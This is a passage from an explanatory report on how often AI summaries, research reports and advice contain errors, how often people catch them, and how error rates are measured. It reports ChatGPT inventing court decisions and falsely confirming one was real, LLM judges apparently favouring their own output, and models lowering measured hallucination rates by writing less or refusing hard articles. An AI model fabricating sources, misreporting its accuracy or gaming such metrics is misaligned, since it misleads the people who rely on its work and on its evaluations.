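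Checking at work also seems patchy. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey of people whose organisations use generative AI. Of these, 27% said employees review all AI-generated content before using it, and about as many said employees review a fifth of it or less. In a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, about 81% of respondents were very or somewhat confident in their AI outputs, 28.4% said they find errors "not very often" and 3.4% said they never do.

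People who rarely find errors can't tell from experience alone whether their tool is accurate or they are poor at checking. The students in the DeepFact study would also have reported few errors compared with the number present. Their misses could be counted only because the study included hidden claims with known answers.

### How people respond to the errors they notice

One hope is that people learn from experience and stop trusting a tool that makes many mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool try to draw ten simple diagrams, such as a chain of boxes with a fork in it. The tool failed one, three or five times, a number assigned at random, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

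The participants then saw a summary of the tool's results and bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each one it drew correctly. For each diagram, a computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price only if they had bid at least as much. With this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

Someone who expected the tool to go on failing at the rate they had just seen, and who didn't mind the risk, would bid $0.50 times its success rate. The average bids were lower than that, and also fell more slowly:

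| Failures seen | $0.50 × success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Participants may have bid low because they had to write the instructions for the tool and doubted that they could do it well. If they thought their instructions would work 60% of the time, the values in the middle column would fall by 12 cents, from $0.27 to $0.15, but the actual bids fell by only six cents. So people did respond to errors, but apparently by less than the errors warranted.

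The difference in bids between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones was small enough to be due to chance ($0.23 against $0.25), although Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy failures to put people off more. The easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more. An obvious blunder may therefore make people less cautious than one might hope.

A diagram suits this experiment because anyone can see whether it matches the sketch. Errors in text are harder to see, and this is the biggest difference between the two. Readers can react only to the errors they notice, so if a tool's error rate is *e* and the reader's detection rate is *d*, the tool appears to have an error rate of *e* × *d*. If a tool gets half of its claims wrong and a reader catches one error in five, the tool appears to get a tenth of its claims wrong. Based on the figures in the table,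 that reader would bid about $0.27 for the tool, while a participant who saw all the errors would bid $0.21.

People will therefore probably learn less from experience with summaries and reports than they did with diagrams. There could be exceptions, because the stakes in the experiment never exceeded 50 cents, and someone who loses their job over a single error may stop using AI permanently.

### Easy checks that nobody made

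People can also miss errors that would take a minute to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case in New York, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. A search of a legal database would have settled the question. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the claimant's lawyers $5,000.

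The Australian government had a similar problem with a report it commissioned from Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. The report assessed a system for making sure people on benefits follow the rules. According to Accounting Today, it cited studies and publications that don't exist, misquoted a judge and included a fake reference to a court decision. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work, and agreed to refund some of its fee.

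An academic search engine would have exposed the invented studies, but neither the firm nor the department that published the report caught them. An outside expert in welfare law did. The government maintained that the errors did not affect the review's substance or recommendations. That may be true, but a reader of the original could not tell which conclusions rested on real research.

In both cases, the person who found the errors knew the subject and had a reason to look. Opposing lawyers are paid partly to find faults in a brief, and a published government report has critics. A summary that one manager reads before a meeting has no such readers, so an invented reference in it may well go unnoticed.

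Public scandals are also a biased sample of errors, because they tend to involve mistakes that are embarrassing and easy to prove, such as an invented court case. It takes an expert to spot a real case that doesn't quite support the argument, and the mistake makes a dull news story, but the tests of research agents suggest that this sort of error is far more common. The number of scandals is therefore a poor guide to how many such errors remain in documents that nobody has challenged.

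### Aids for reviewers

The best-supported aids give a reviewer something specific to examine. Besides the audits in the DeepFact study, the clearest example is a 2022 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, according to *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-annotated wrong answers (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

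If an unaided reader finds four flaws out of ten, a 50% improvement means finding six and still missing four. But the critiques also pointed out important information that the summaries had left out. The summaries were relatively simple, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to subjects where finding a flaw takes expertise.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Several studies have found that judges choose the right answer more often this way than when they hear from a single model that may be arguing for the wrong one. In many of these tests, the questions were about a story that the judge couldn't read in full, and the debaters quoted from it as evidence. The judge was in much the same position as someone who reads a summary instead of the document. A quotation lets the judge check one point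 without reading the rest, though a debater can still choose one that misleads out of context. Recchia and colleagues think the advantage may shrink on harder questions, where judges are more likely to rely on shortcuts such as trusting the argument that reads more smoothly.

Developers can also train the model that produces the answers to make them easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, whose work *FindTheFlaws* also describes, trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could verify. The solutions became easier for people to follow, but the model got slightly fewer of them right. The loss of accuracy might be larger for a research report, which has no single correct answer to train towards.

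There is much less evidence that simply warning people helps. According to 商傳媒, the summary in the memory experiment misled participants just as much when they were told that AI had written it, and their familiarity with AI and trust in it made no difference either. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews were already sceptical of the summaries. They ranked them below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summaries were the stronger influence on them about twice as often as they realised, and often swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful. A label that encourages scepticism can't do much for readers who are already sceptical and don't notice that the text has influenced them.

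An extra approval step made little difference to accuracy in the DeepFact study. Huang and colleagues tried a stricter rule under which the answer key changed only if both the student and a second AI agent accepted the challenge. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second audit but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The extra step presumably blocked some good changes as well as bad ones.

Most research on these aids measures whether a reviewer reaches the right verdict, and Recchia and colleagues point out that far less examines whether the reviewer found the real flaw. This matters for summaries because if the coach rejects a report on ankle braces only because he mistakenly doubts the price, he will change the price and send the report back to the players without correcting its misreading of the trial.

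## How error rates are measured

Researchers need error rates that don't depend on whether one particular reader noticed a mistake. Their main methods replace a hard question, such as whether a report is accurate, with many small ones that a person or program can answer. Each method misses some errors, and nearly all rely at some point on human labels.

### Splitting a text into claims

A widely used method for long texts has four steps:

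1. Split the text into self-contained atomic claims.
2. Find the evidence. For a summary this is the source document, and for text a model wrote from memory it may be an encyclopedia or a web search.
3. Label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. Calculate the precision:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits biographies into individual claims and labels each by whether Wikipedia supports it. SAFE (Google DeepMind, 2024) checks each claim with Google Search instead. An LLM now usually does the splitting and labelling, and it can fail at either step. The LLM that Xu and colleagues used to split Google's AI Overviews missed about one claim in six, so any errors in those claims went uncounted.

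The first summary of Reyes's visit made ten claims, and the doctor's note supported seven of them, so its precision was 70%. A model could easily score higher by writing less. "Daniel Reyes is 34. He twisted his ankle" makes two claims and has a precision of 100%, but it would be almost useless to his next doctor.

To penalise omissions, researchers first list the facts that a good text must contain, and then calculate recall:

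recall = required facts that the text contains ÷ all required facts

Suppose there are five required facts: Reyes twisted his ankle, it happened on Sunday, he is allergic to ibuprofen, he should rest the ankle for a week, and he should come back if it still hurts. The last column below combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into a single score called F1, which is 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

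| Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with ten claims | 7/10 | 4/5 | 0.75 |
| "Daniel Reyes is 34. He twisted his ankle." | 2/2 | 1/5 | 0.33 |
| "Reyes twisted his ankle on Sunday. He is allergic to ibuprofen and should rest the ankle for a week." | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0.89 |

The second summary scores poorly on recall, but the first and third both score 80%, even though leaving out the allergy is much more serious than leaving out the advice to come back. Weighting the facts by importance can fix this. If the allergy counts five times as much as any other fact, recall is 4/9 (44%) for the first summary, which omits the allergy, and 8/9 (89%) for the third, which omits the advice. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a pharmacist and a physiotherapist might choose different ones.

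SAFE calculates recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target number, *K*, up to a maximum of 100%. This penalises very short answers and avoids the work of writing a list of required facts for every question. But a model can reach the target with true facts that nobody needed, so the measure can't detect when a particular important fact is missing.

Splitting a text into separate claims can also hide errors in how those claims fit together. Copilot's answer about Elon Musk's resignation wrongly linked two real events, and a checker would catch the error only if the list of claims included the link. The same is true when a text gives events in the wrong order, or when a paragraph leaves a false impression even though every sentence in it is accurate.

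### Trained detectors and leaderboards

A quicker method is to train a small model to give each summary a single score for how well it matches its source. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors and correctors, runs a public leaderboard this way. Each LLM summarises a fixed set of articles, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores every summary between 0 and 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

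The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By 2025 the leading models had similarly low error rates, so Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Error rates on the new articles were much higher. When the new version launched, Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, while the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

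All of these models are at least about a year old, so the scores don't describe current ones. The scores also can't show whether models had become less faithful since the first version, because both the articles and the instructions changed.

These rates measure the share of outputs that contain at least one error. If a summary has 20 claims and errors are independent, a 13.6% chance of at least one error corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per claim.

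Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro, but it isn't necessarily the better summariser, because a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. The instructions limit a summary to a fifth of the article's length but set no minimum, and HHEM doesn't penalise omissions. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers spot models that write very little. It also reports refusals separately from the hallucination rate, since a model could otherwise improve its rate by declining to summarise hard articles.

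The instructions also forbid inference, so a reasoning model that works out an obvious but unstated consequence may score worse than one that copies phrases. This may partly explain why several reasoning models did badly, although Vectara doesn't test that explanation.

A detector's own mistakes distort the rates. If *e* is the true share of bad summaries, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags, then

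measured rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A model with a true error rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 8.75%, and one with a true error rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 12.5%. The second model makes twice as many errors but appears to make only about 1.4 times as many.

The two models are still in the right order because *s* and *f* are the same for both, but these values might differ between models. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of the better model's good summaries, perhaps because that model paraphrases more, and only 3% of the worse model's, the measured rates become 11.6% for the better model and 10.7% for the worse one. A researcher who knows *s* and *f* can solve the equation for *e*, but needs separate values for each model, and people have to check summaries by hand to get them.

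*FaithBench* tests hallucination detectors on summaries from Vectara's first leaderboard, chosen because popular detectors disagreed about them. People marked the hallucinations, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time on these summaries.

The choice of cases accounts for much of this near-chance accuracy. If two detectors disagree about every summary in a set, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy must be 50% however good they are. The result shows that detectors are unreliable on hard cases but doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary ones.

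*FaithBench* also shows how much an error rate depends on what researchers count. Its annotators could mark an addition as "benign" if common knowledge supported it and a reader would accept it, or as "questionable" if people would probably disagree about it. HHEM uses a single threshold and has neither category.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, an LLM judge that checks a summary for hallucinations after being given examples that people labelled in other models' summaries of the same article. Its judgements matched human ones more often than those of existing automatic methods did. The examples probably help because models tend to make mistakes on the same passages, but the method works only for articles that people have already annotated.

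The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports error rates, as measured by FaithJudge, for models from 2024 and 2025. They ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 6.65%, almost the same as the cheaper Flash's.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reviewed the test sets for detectors and found a severe shortage of ones with long sources, partly because long sources are hard for people to annotate. Detectors have therefore been tested least on long documents, which are the ones people most want summarised.

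### Checklists for reports and advice

A research report or a piece of advice often has no single source to compare it with. Researchers instead write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain or avoid, and check the answer against it. LiveResearchBench and DRACO use rubrics to grade research agents' reports, and NOHARM similarly checks medical advice against a set of rated actions.

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, applied the method to 12,553 biomedical research questions that nobody has answered yet. An LLM drafts five to eight criteria for each question, and the list then stays fixed. Some criteria require the answer to include a fact, admit an uncertainty or back a claim with evidence. Others require it to avoid something, such as presenting an open question as settled. Each criterion has a weight of 1 to 3, and an LLM judge marks it as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0).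 The score is

sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights,

and an answer passes if it scores at least 0.5.

Here is how a shortened checklist might work for the coach's report on whether ankle braces prevent sprains in footballers:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the trial in footballers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit that results from basketball may not apply | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
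| Back the main findings with evidence | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Avoid presenting braces as proven for footballers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The report gets 4 points out of 8, just enough to pass, even though it leaves out the one trial that answers the coach's question. A reader who wants to know whether an agent misses critical evidence should look at the marks for that criterion instead of the pass rate.

LLM judges agreed far more when they scored answers against fixed checklists. When two judges scored answers on a few general qualities, their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.35, where 1 means they ranked the answers identically. With the checklists, the correlation rose to 0.82. Judges given only a general instruction may interpret "well-grounded" differently, but they can usually agree on whether an answer mentions a particular protein.

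Agreement doesn't make the scores right, though. If a checklist leaves out an important fact, every judge who uses it will overlook the same omission. Both scores came from LLMs, and Jeong has not yet compared them with medical experts' scores.

The LLM that drafted the checklists had a model-written reference answer to work from. An LLM judge checked a sample of roughly 360 citations in those answers and found that about 74% did not support their claims. Jeong didn't use the reference answers as a marking key, but errors in them could still have influenced the checklists' criteria.

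Checklists also miss errors that nobody predicted. If the coach's report included an invented statistic about knee injuries, none of the four criteria above would cover it. Splitting the report into claims would find the statistic but not the missing trial, so the two methods work best together.

Answers that only look well sourced may also score well. GLM-5.1, one of the models in the study, passed 26.6% of the 657 hardest questions when it could search medical databases and 30.8% when it couldn't. It did at least as well without the databases on every type of criterion, including those that required evidence. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better with the databases (66.7% against 60.8%). Jeong interprets the results as showing that search stops helping on the hardest questions. Another possibility is that the judge gave credit for citations from memory, because it read only the answer and the record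 of searches, not the cited papers.

The way hard questions are selected can also make scores on them misleading. Jeong selected those 657 questions because three models had all failed them, with pass rates of effectively zero. When the same models tried again at a lower temperature, GLM-5.1 passed more than a quarter. The temperature may have mattered, but some of the original failures were probably bad luck, and a model will do better on those questions at any setting. In a later rerun at the same temperature, 46.5% of the borderline questions changed category, which supports this explanation.

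### LLMs as judges

Nearly all of these methods now use an LLM to decide whether a source supports a claim or an answer meets a criterion. This is fast and cheap, but the result can change a lot depending on which LLM is used. Jeong had two models check whether the papers cited by three research agents supported the claims attached to them. GLM-5.1 classed 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, and Claude Opus 4.7 classed 10.6% that way.

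The treatment of partial support matters even more. GLM-5.1 rated 46.7% of the citations as partly supporting their claims. Counting those as failures would raise the error rate from 15.9% to 62.6%. (The paper's text gives a lower figure for partial support, 28.1%, which would make it 44%.)

Simple bugs can also greatly distort measured error rates. Jeong's first check for invented citations gave a rate more than ten times too high because the program treated a temporary error from an overloaded database as proof that the paper didn't exist. The corrected rate was 0.7% of 4,863 citations. In the check for support, about 11% of the extracted "claims" were fragments of reference lists, and the judge marked many of these unsupported because they contained no claim to assess.

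Researchers often report how well two judges agree as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each approve 85% of citations at random, they will agree 74.5% of the time. Jeong's two LLM judges had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.755. At those approval rates, they would have agreed on about 94% of citations. In a preliminary check by people who weren't medical experts, kappa was only 0.29 with one judge and 0.51 with the other. At the same approval rates, that would mean agreement on 82% and 87% of citations, compared with 74.5% by chance. The people flagged fewer citations than the LLMs, but it isn't clear who was right.

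LLM judges have well-known biases. They tend to prefer longer answers, can favour whichever answer comes first, and may rate their own work more generously. Jeong's results may show the last of these. GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus on the other two models' citations, by 7.2 and 5.5 percentage points, but 8.2 points more lenient on its own. The judges could assess only 97 of GLM-5.1's citations, so the 8.2-point difference amounts to about eight citations and could be chance. GLM-5.1 still rated its own citations as the worst of the three models'.

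The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models decide whether research proposals were sound, and compared their verdicts with experts'. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B approved every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the weak ones but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. In a set where half the proposals were sound, switching to the harsher prompt would lower the share approved from 97% to 59%.

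In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had models mark errors in short hotel descriptions. When they told the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct description, the models marked more errors, not fewer.

LLM judges do worst where even experts find it hard to say what makes an answer good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. On the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

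The human figure of 77% depends on careful selection. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for scores that researchers gave after the discussion and felt strongly about, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs scored at least two points apart. Some of the early disagreement was about which techniques would work, but some arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. The 77% therefore applies to pairs on which experts were likely to agree, and experts would do worse on pairs drawn at random.

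Disagreement between researchers also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *q* is about 87%, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. A model that scores 60% does worse than the researchers, but it is about 27 percentage points below a perfect judge, not 40.

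With 92 pairs, the models' scores are very uncertain. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20, so the best model's result barely differs from guessing. That model was also the best of many, and if ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is nearly a third.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the remaining 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely such proposals address the question. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the full test, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better judge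 of research.

### Human labels that overlook single errors

Researchers usually validate a detector or an LLM judge by comparing its output with human labels. In many summary datasets, a person has labelled each summary as a whole either faithful or unfaithful, and a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make it unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the annotators had followed that rule.

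They had five small open-weight LLMs judge every sentence in four such collections, scoring supported sentences 1 and unsupported ones 0. For each summary they took both the minimum score, which follows the strict rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit, then calculated how closely each measure correlated with the human labels. If people apply the strict rule, the minimum should correlate more closely.

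The mean did better for all five judges on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. The table has the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, along with the results of a manual check:

| Collection | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
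| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Zhang and colleagues call this tendency "Averaging Bias". The gaps between the correlations are small, but in their simulation even frequent averaging produced only small gaps. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation would lead by only 0.03 even if people had averaged in 60% of cases.

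The judges' mistakes could also produce this pattern, because with the minimum, one false alarm makes a good summary count as bad. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of sentences would flag at least one sentence in 57% of faithful eight-sentence summaries, and eight sentences is about the average length in DiverSumm. Zhang and colleagues therefore worked out how inaccurate a judge could be before false alarms explained the result, and had a person label 492 sentences to measure the judges' accuracy. All five judges' error rates were below that limit. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection.

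The manual check is easier to interpret. For each collection, an annotator reviewed up to 25 summaries that people had labelled faithful but all five judges had flagged (the paper's limitations section gives 20). Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 contained errors. This would mean that roughly three in ten "faithful" labels in AggreFact-Other are wrong.

That estimate is rough because it is based on 28 sentences. For DiverSumm, with five confirmed errors out of ten, the true share could be from about 24% to 76%. The check also covered only summaries that all five judges had flagged, so it would have missed any error that even one of them overlooked.

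The name "Averaging Bias" implies that people noticed the bad sentence and forgave it, but they may have missed it. Suppose an annotator follows the strict rule but notices each error only half the time. They will reject 50% of summaries with one error and 88% of those with three, so their labels will track the number of errors as if they had been averaging. Given how many planted errors the students in the DeepFact study missed, missed errors seem at least as likely an explanation as forgiven ones. The remedy would also differ, because reminding people of the rule might stop them forgiving errors but wouldn't help them find any.

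Either way, a detector scores lower for flagging a real error in a summary labelled "faithful" than for overlooking it. A detector can therefore rank first by missing the same errors that people miss. Asking people to label single sentences reduces the problem but may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues found that people had marked some sentences as faithful even though part of the sentence had no support.

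### People mark different errors

Asking people to mark the exact words that are wrong should produce better evidence than asking them for one label per summary. Schmidtová and colleagues tried this with 496 pairs of hotel descriptions and "highlights" (one-line summaries that a travel website might display). They recruited 124 paid participants through the website Prolific and had two of them mark each highlight.

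The two sets of annotators marked about the same number of errors, but mostly in different places. With one set as the reference and any overlap counted as a match, the other set's F1 was 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones. When the error type also had to match, F1 was 0.20 and 0.11. Two studies of the same texts could therefore report the same error rate even if their annotators disagreed about most of the errors.

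Experts from the travel company Trivago checked a sample of the passages that annotators had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half. Annotators marked a problem in 42% of highlights, but the true figure would be nearer 20% if the false marks were spread evenly. The researchers suspect that annotators marked details as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description. Averaging Bias has the opposite effect, so human labels can overstate or understate error rates depending on the task.

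Carelessness accounts for some of this. Each person's batch included two planted errors meant to be obvious, such as a hotel in Dubai with a view across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the annotators passed these checks, although the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing.

Two of the three LLMs tested, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the same checks, but none could replace careful people. GPT-4o marked 258 errors in the longer descriptions, compared with 176 and 154 for the two groups of people, and it often gave nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked very few errors, but the ones it marked were real errors. The highlights would therefore have seemed full of errors to anyone using GPT-4o alone and nearly perfect to anyone using o3-mini.

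Word overlap, which involves no understanding of the text, did surprisingly well. In a separate set of 120 highlights, each with about 20 usable human judgements, the share of a highlight's words that also appeared in the description had a correlation of 0.63 with people's judgements, compared with 0.67 for the best trained model. Word overlap is a reasonable simple check for invented content, such as the Hudson River, but a very poor one for dropped qualifiers. It would give a perfect score to "a worn boot caused the fall", since every word of that sentence is in the doctor's note.

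People can produce much better labels with more time and support, as the discussions in TASTE and the audits in the DeepFact study showed. These methods are far more expensive than a single pass by an online annotator, which is partly why test sets with good labels are small.

### Why good benchmarks rank models differently

Two benchmarks can each be sound and still put the same models in a different order, because they measure different things. Jeong's study contains a clear example:

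| Model | Medical exam questions answered correctly | Hard research questions passed | Citations to a paper that doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 91.0% | 26.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 90.3% | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 90.1% | 6.2% | 13.1% |

The three models score almost the same on the MedQA exam. GLM-5.1 is far ahead on the research questions, but the ranking is reversed on citations, where it is by far the worst.

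The difference in how much the models cite helps explain the reversal. GLM-5.1 gave 97 citations that the judges could assess, and DeepSeek-V4 gave 3,342. An answer scores well on a checklist mostly by including the right facts and stating the right uncertainties, which a model can do from memory with few citations. The citation measure assesses only the citations. GLM-5.1's 56.7% comes from a small sample, but the second judge also ranked the model last.

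The choice of questions can also change how models rank. Of the six open-weight models that Jeong compared, Qwen3.5-397B had the highest MedQA score (93.8%), but it passed fewer of the hard research questions than GLM-5.1 did (22.8%). When nearly every model passes a test, their scores are close, so the ranking depends on a handful of questions.

Counting omissions matters most when a benchmark tests summaries. In the conversation study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 left out far fewer key facts than GPT-4o, but the two were almost tied on faithfulness, so a test of faithfulness alone could rank either one first by chance.

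Someone choosing a model should therefore start by identifying which mistake would do the most harm. A journalist who will quote a report's sources needs a model with a low rate of bad citations. A doctor who will read a summary instead of the full record needs one with high recall for facts like Reyes's allergy, and can learn almost nothing about that recall from a leaderboard of hallucination rates.

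## Whether errors are more common in these tasks or only less often caught

Someone who calls AI unreliable at summaries, research reports and advice might mean that models make more mistakes in these tasks than in others, or that more of their mistakes get past the people checking them. Both would leave the reader with more errors, because

errors reaching the reader = errors made × (1 − detection rate).

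Suppose a model gets 10% of the functions in a program wrong, and the tests catch 95% of those. Then 0.5% of the functions reach the user with an error. Suppose the same model gets only 3% of the claims in its summaries wrong, but readers catch just 40% of those. Then 1.8% of the claims are wrong and nobody notices. The model's error rate is less than a third as high in the summaries, yet 3.6 times as many errors survive. (A function and a claim aren't really equivalent units, so the comparison is only illustrative.)

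The user would probably get the opposite impression, because they would notice errors in 9.5% of the functions but only 1.2% of the claims, making the code look about eight times as bad. Reducing uncaught errors in the summaries to 0.5% of claims would require readers to catch 83% of the errors, or the model to get about 0.8% of claims wrong instead of 3%.

There is good evidence that many errors in reports survive checking. The students in the DeepFact study caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, even though the reports were on their own subjects. If a test suite caught 95% of the errors in a program (an invented figure, and real test suites vary), five to nine times as many errors would survive in the reports at the same underlying error rate. A model could clearly make fewer errors in reports than in code and still leave more of them uncaught.

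### Error rates across tasks

It is harder to find out whether models also make more errors in these tasks, because that requires testing the same models on several kinds of work. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, come closest. They scored 15 models on long answers based on a supplied document, including summaries, and on short questions that the models answered with web search or from memory. They also asked questions about images. These are the scores for five of the models:

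| Model | From a document | With web search | From memory | About images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% | 44.1% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% | 39.2% |

Working from a document was moderately difficult compared with the other tasks. Of the 15 models, 13 scored lower on documents than on web search, but 11 scored higher on documents than on questions from memory, and 13 scored higher on documents than on images.

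The columns aren't really comparable, though, because Cheng and colleagues selected the questions for each test differently. For the memory test, they kept only questions that five other models had all failed to answer. For the search test, they removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. They didn't filter the document tasks this way, and they told the task writers to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

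The marking also differs. A single unsupported claim fails a whole document-based answer, while each memory question asks for only one fact. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on the document-based test. If each answer makes 20 claims and errors are independent, that score means about 1.8% of its claims lack support. On the memory questions, it failed to give the right fact 23.6% of the time. On those assumptions, it did far better per claim when it had a document to work from.

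The document scores also depend on two LLM judges, which agreed with people on 76% and 72% of a sample of 320 answers. About 79% of those answers were well supported, so a judge that approved every answer, and therefore caught no errors, would have agreed with people slightly more often.

Newer scores show much the same pattern. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search test with 85.6% and the memory test with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Another issue put the model's average over all four tests at 67.7%, so its scores for documents and images must have averaged only about 53%.

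Comparing separate benchmarks is even less informative. People who build benchmarks want tasks that the leading models often fail, so scores largely reflect how hard they made the test. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether AI agents can carry out legal work, such as research memos and due diligence, without exact instructions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 41.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scores 51% on FrontierCode v1.1, a coding test. The difference between these scores doesn't show that law is harder than programming for AI.

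### What goes wrong when a model fails

Another approach is to collect failures from many tasks and see what they have in common. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did this for 83 models on 35 datasets covering medicine, tables, code and general abilities. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total. An LLM compared each wrong answer with the reference answer and, where possible, with other models' correct answers, then described the first major error. An LLM grouped these descriptions into a list of 17 error types called ErrorAtlas.

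Faulty logic was the most common type, and "Missing Required Element" came second. "Factual Error", which includes fabricated facts, was eleventh. The missing elements included partly answered questions and ignored instructions, so the category is broader than omission in a summary. The ranking also depends on the mix of datasets, since a mix with more history questions would probably produce more factual errors.

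These results can't show that models fail more often at summaries than at code, because the researchers looked only at answers that were already wrong. They do show that omissions are common well beyond summaries. This matters because LLM judges, at least, have much more trouble catching omissions than other errors. The invented summaries from earlier show how much difference that can make if readers share the weakness. Suppose the 3% of errors consists of 1% unsupported claims, of which readers catch 80%, and 2% omissions, of which they catch 20%:

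| Error | Made | Caught | Reaching the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Omissions | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Total | 3% | 40% | 1.8% |

Halving the unsupported claims would lower the total that reaches the reader from 1.8% to 1.7%. Halving the omissions would lower it to 1.0%.

### Simple questions that models still get wrong

Models also make many errors in tasks that don't involve combining sources. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects.

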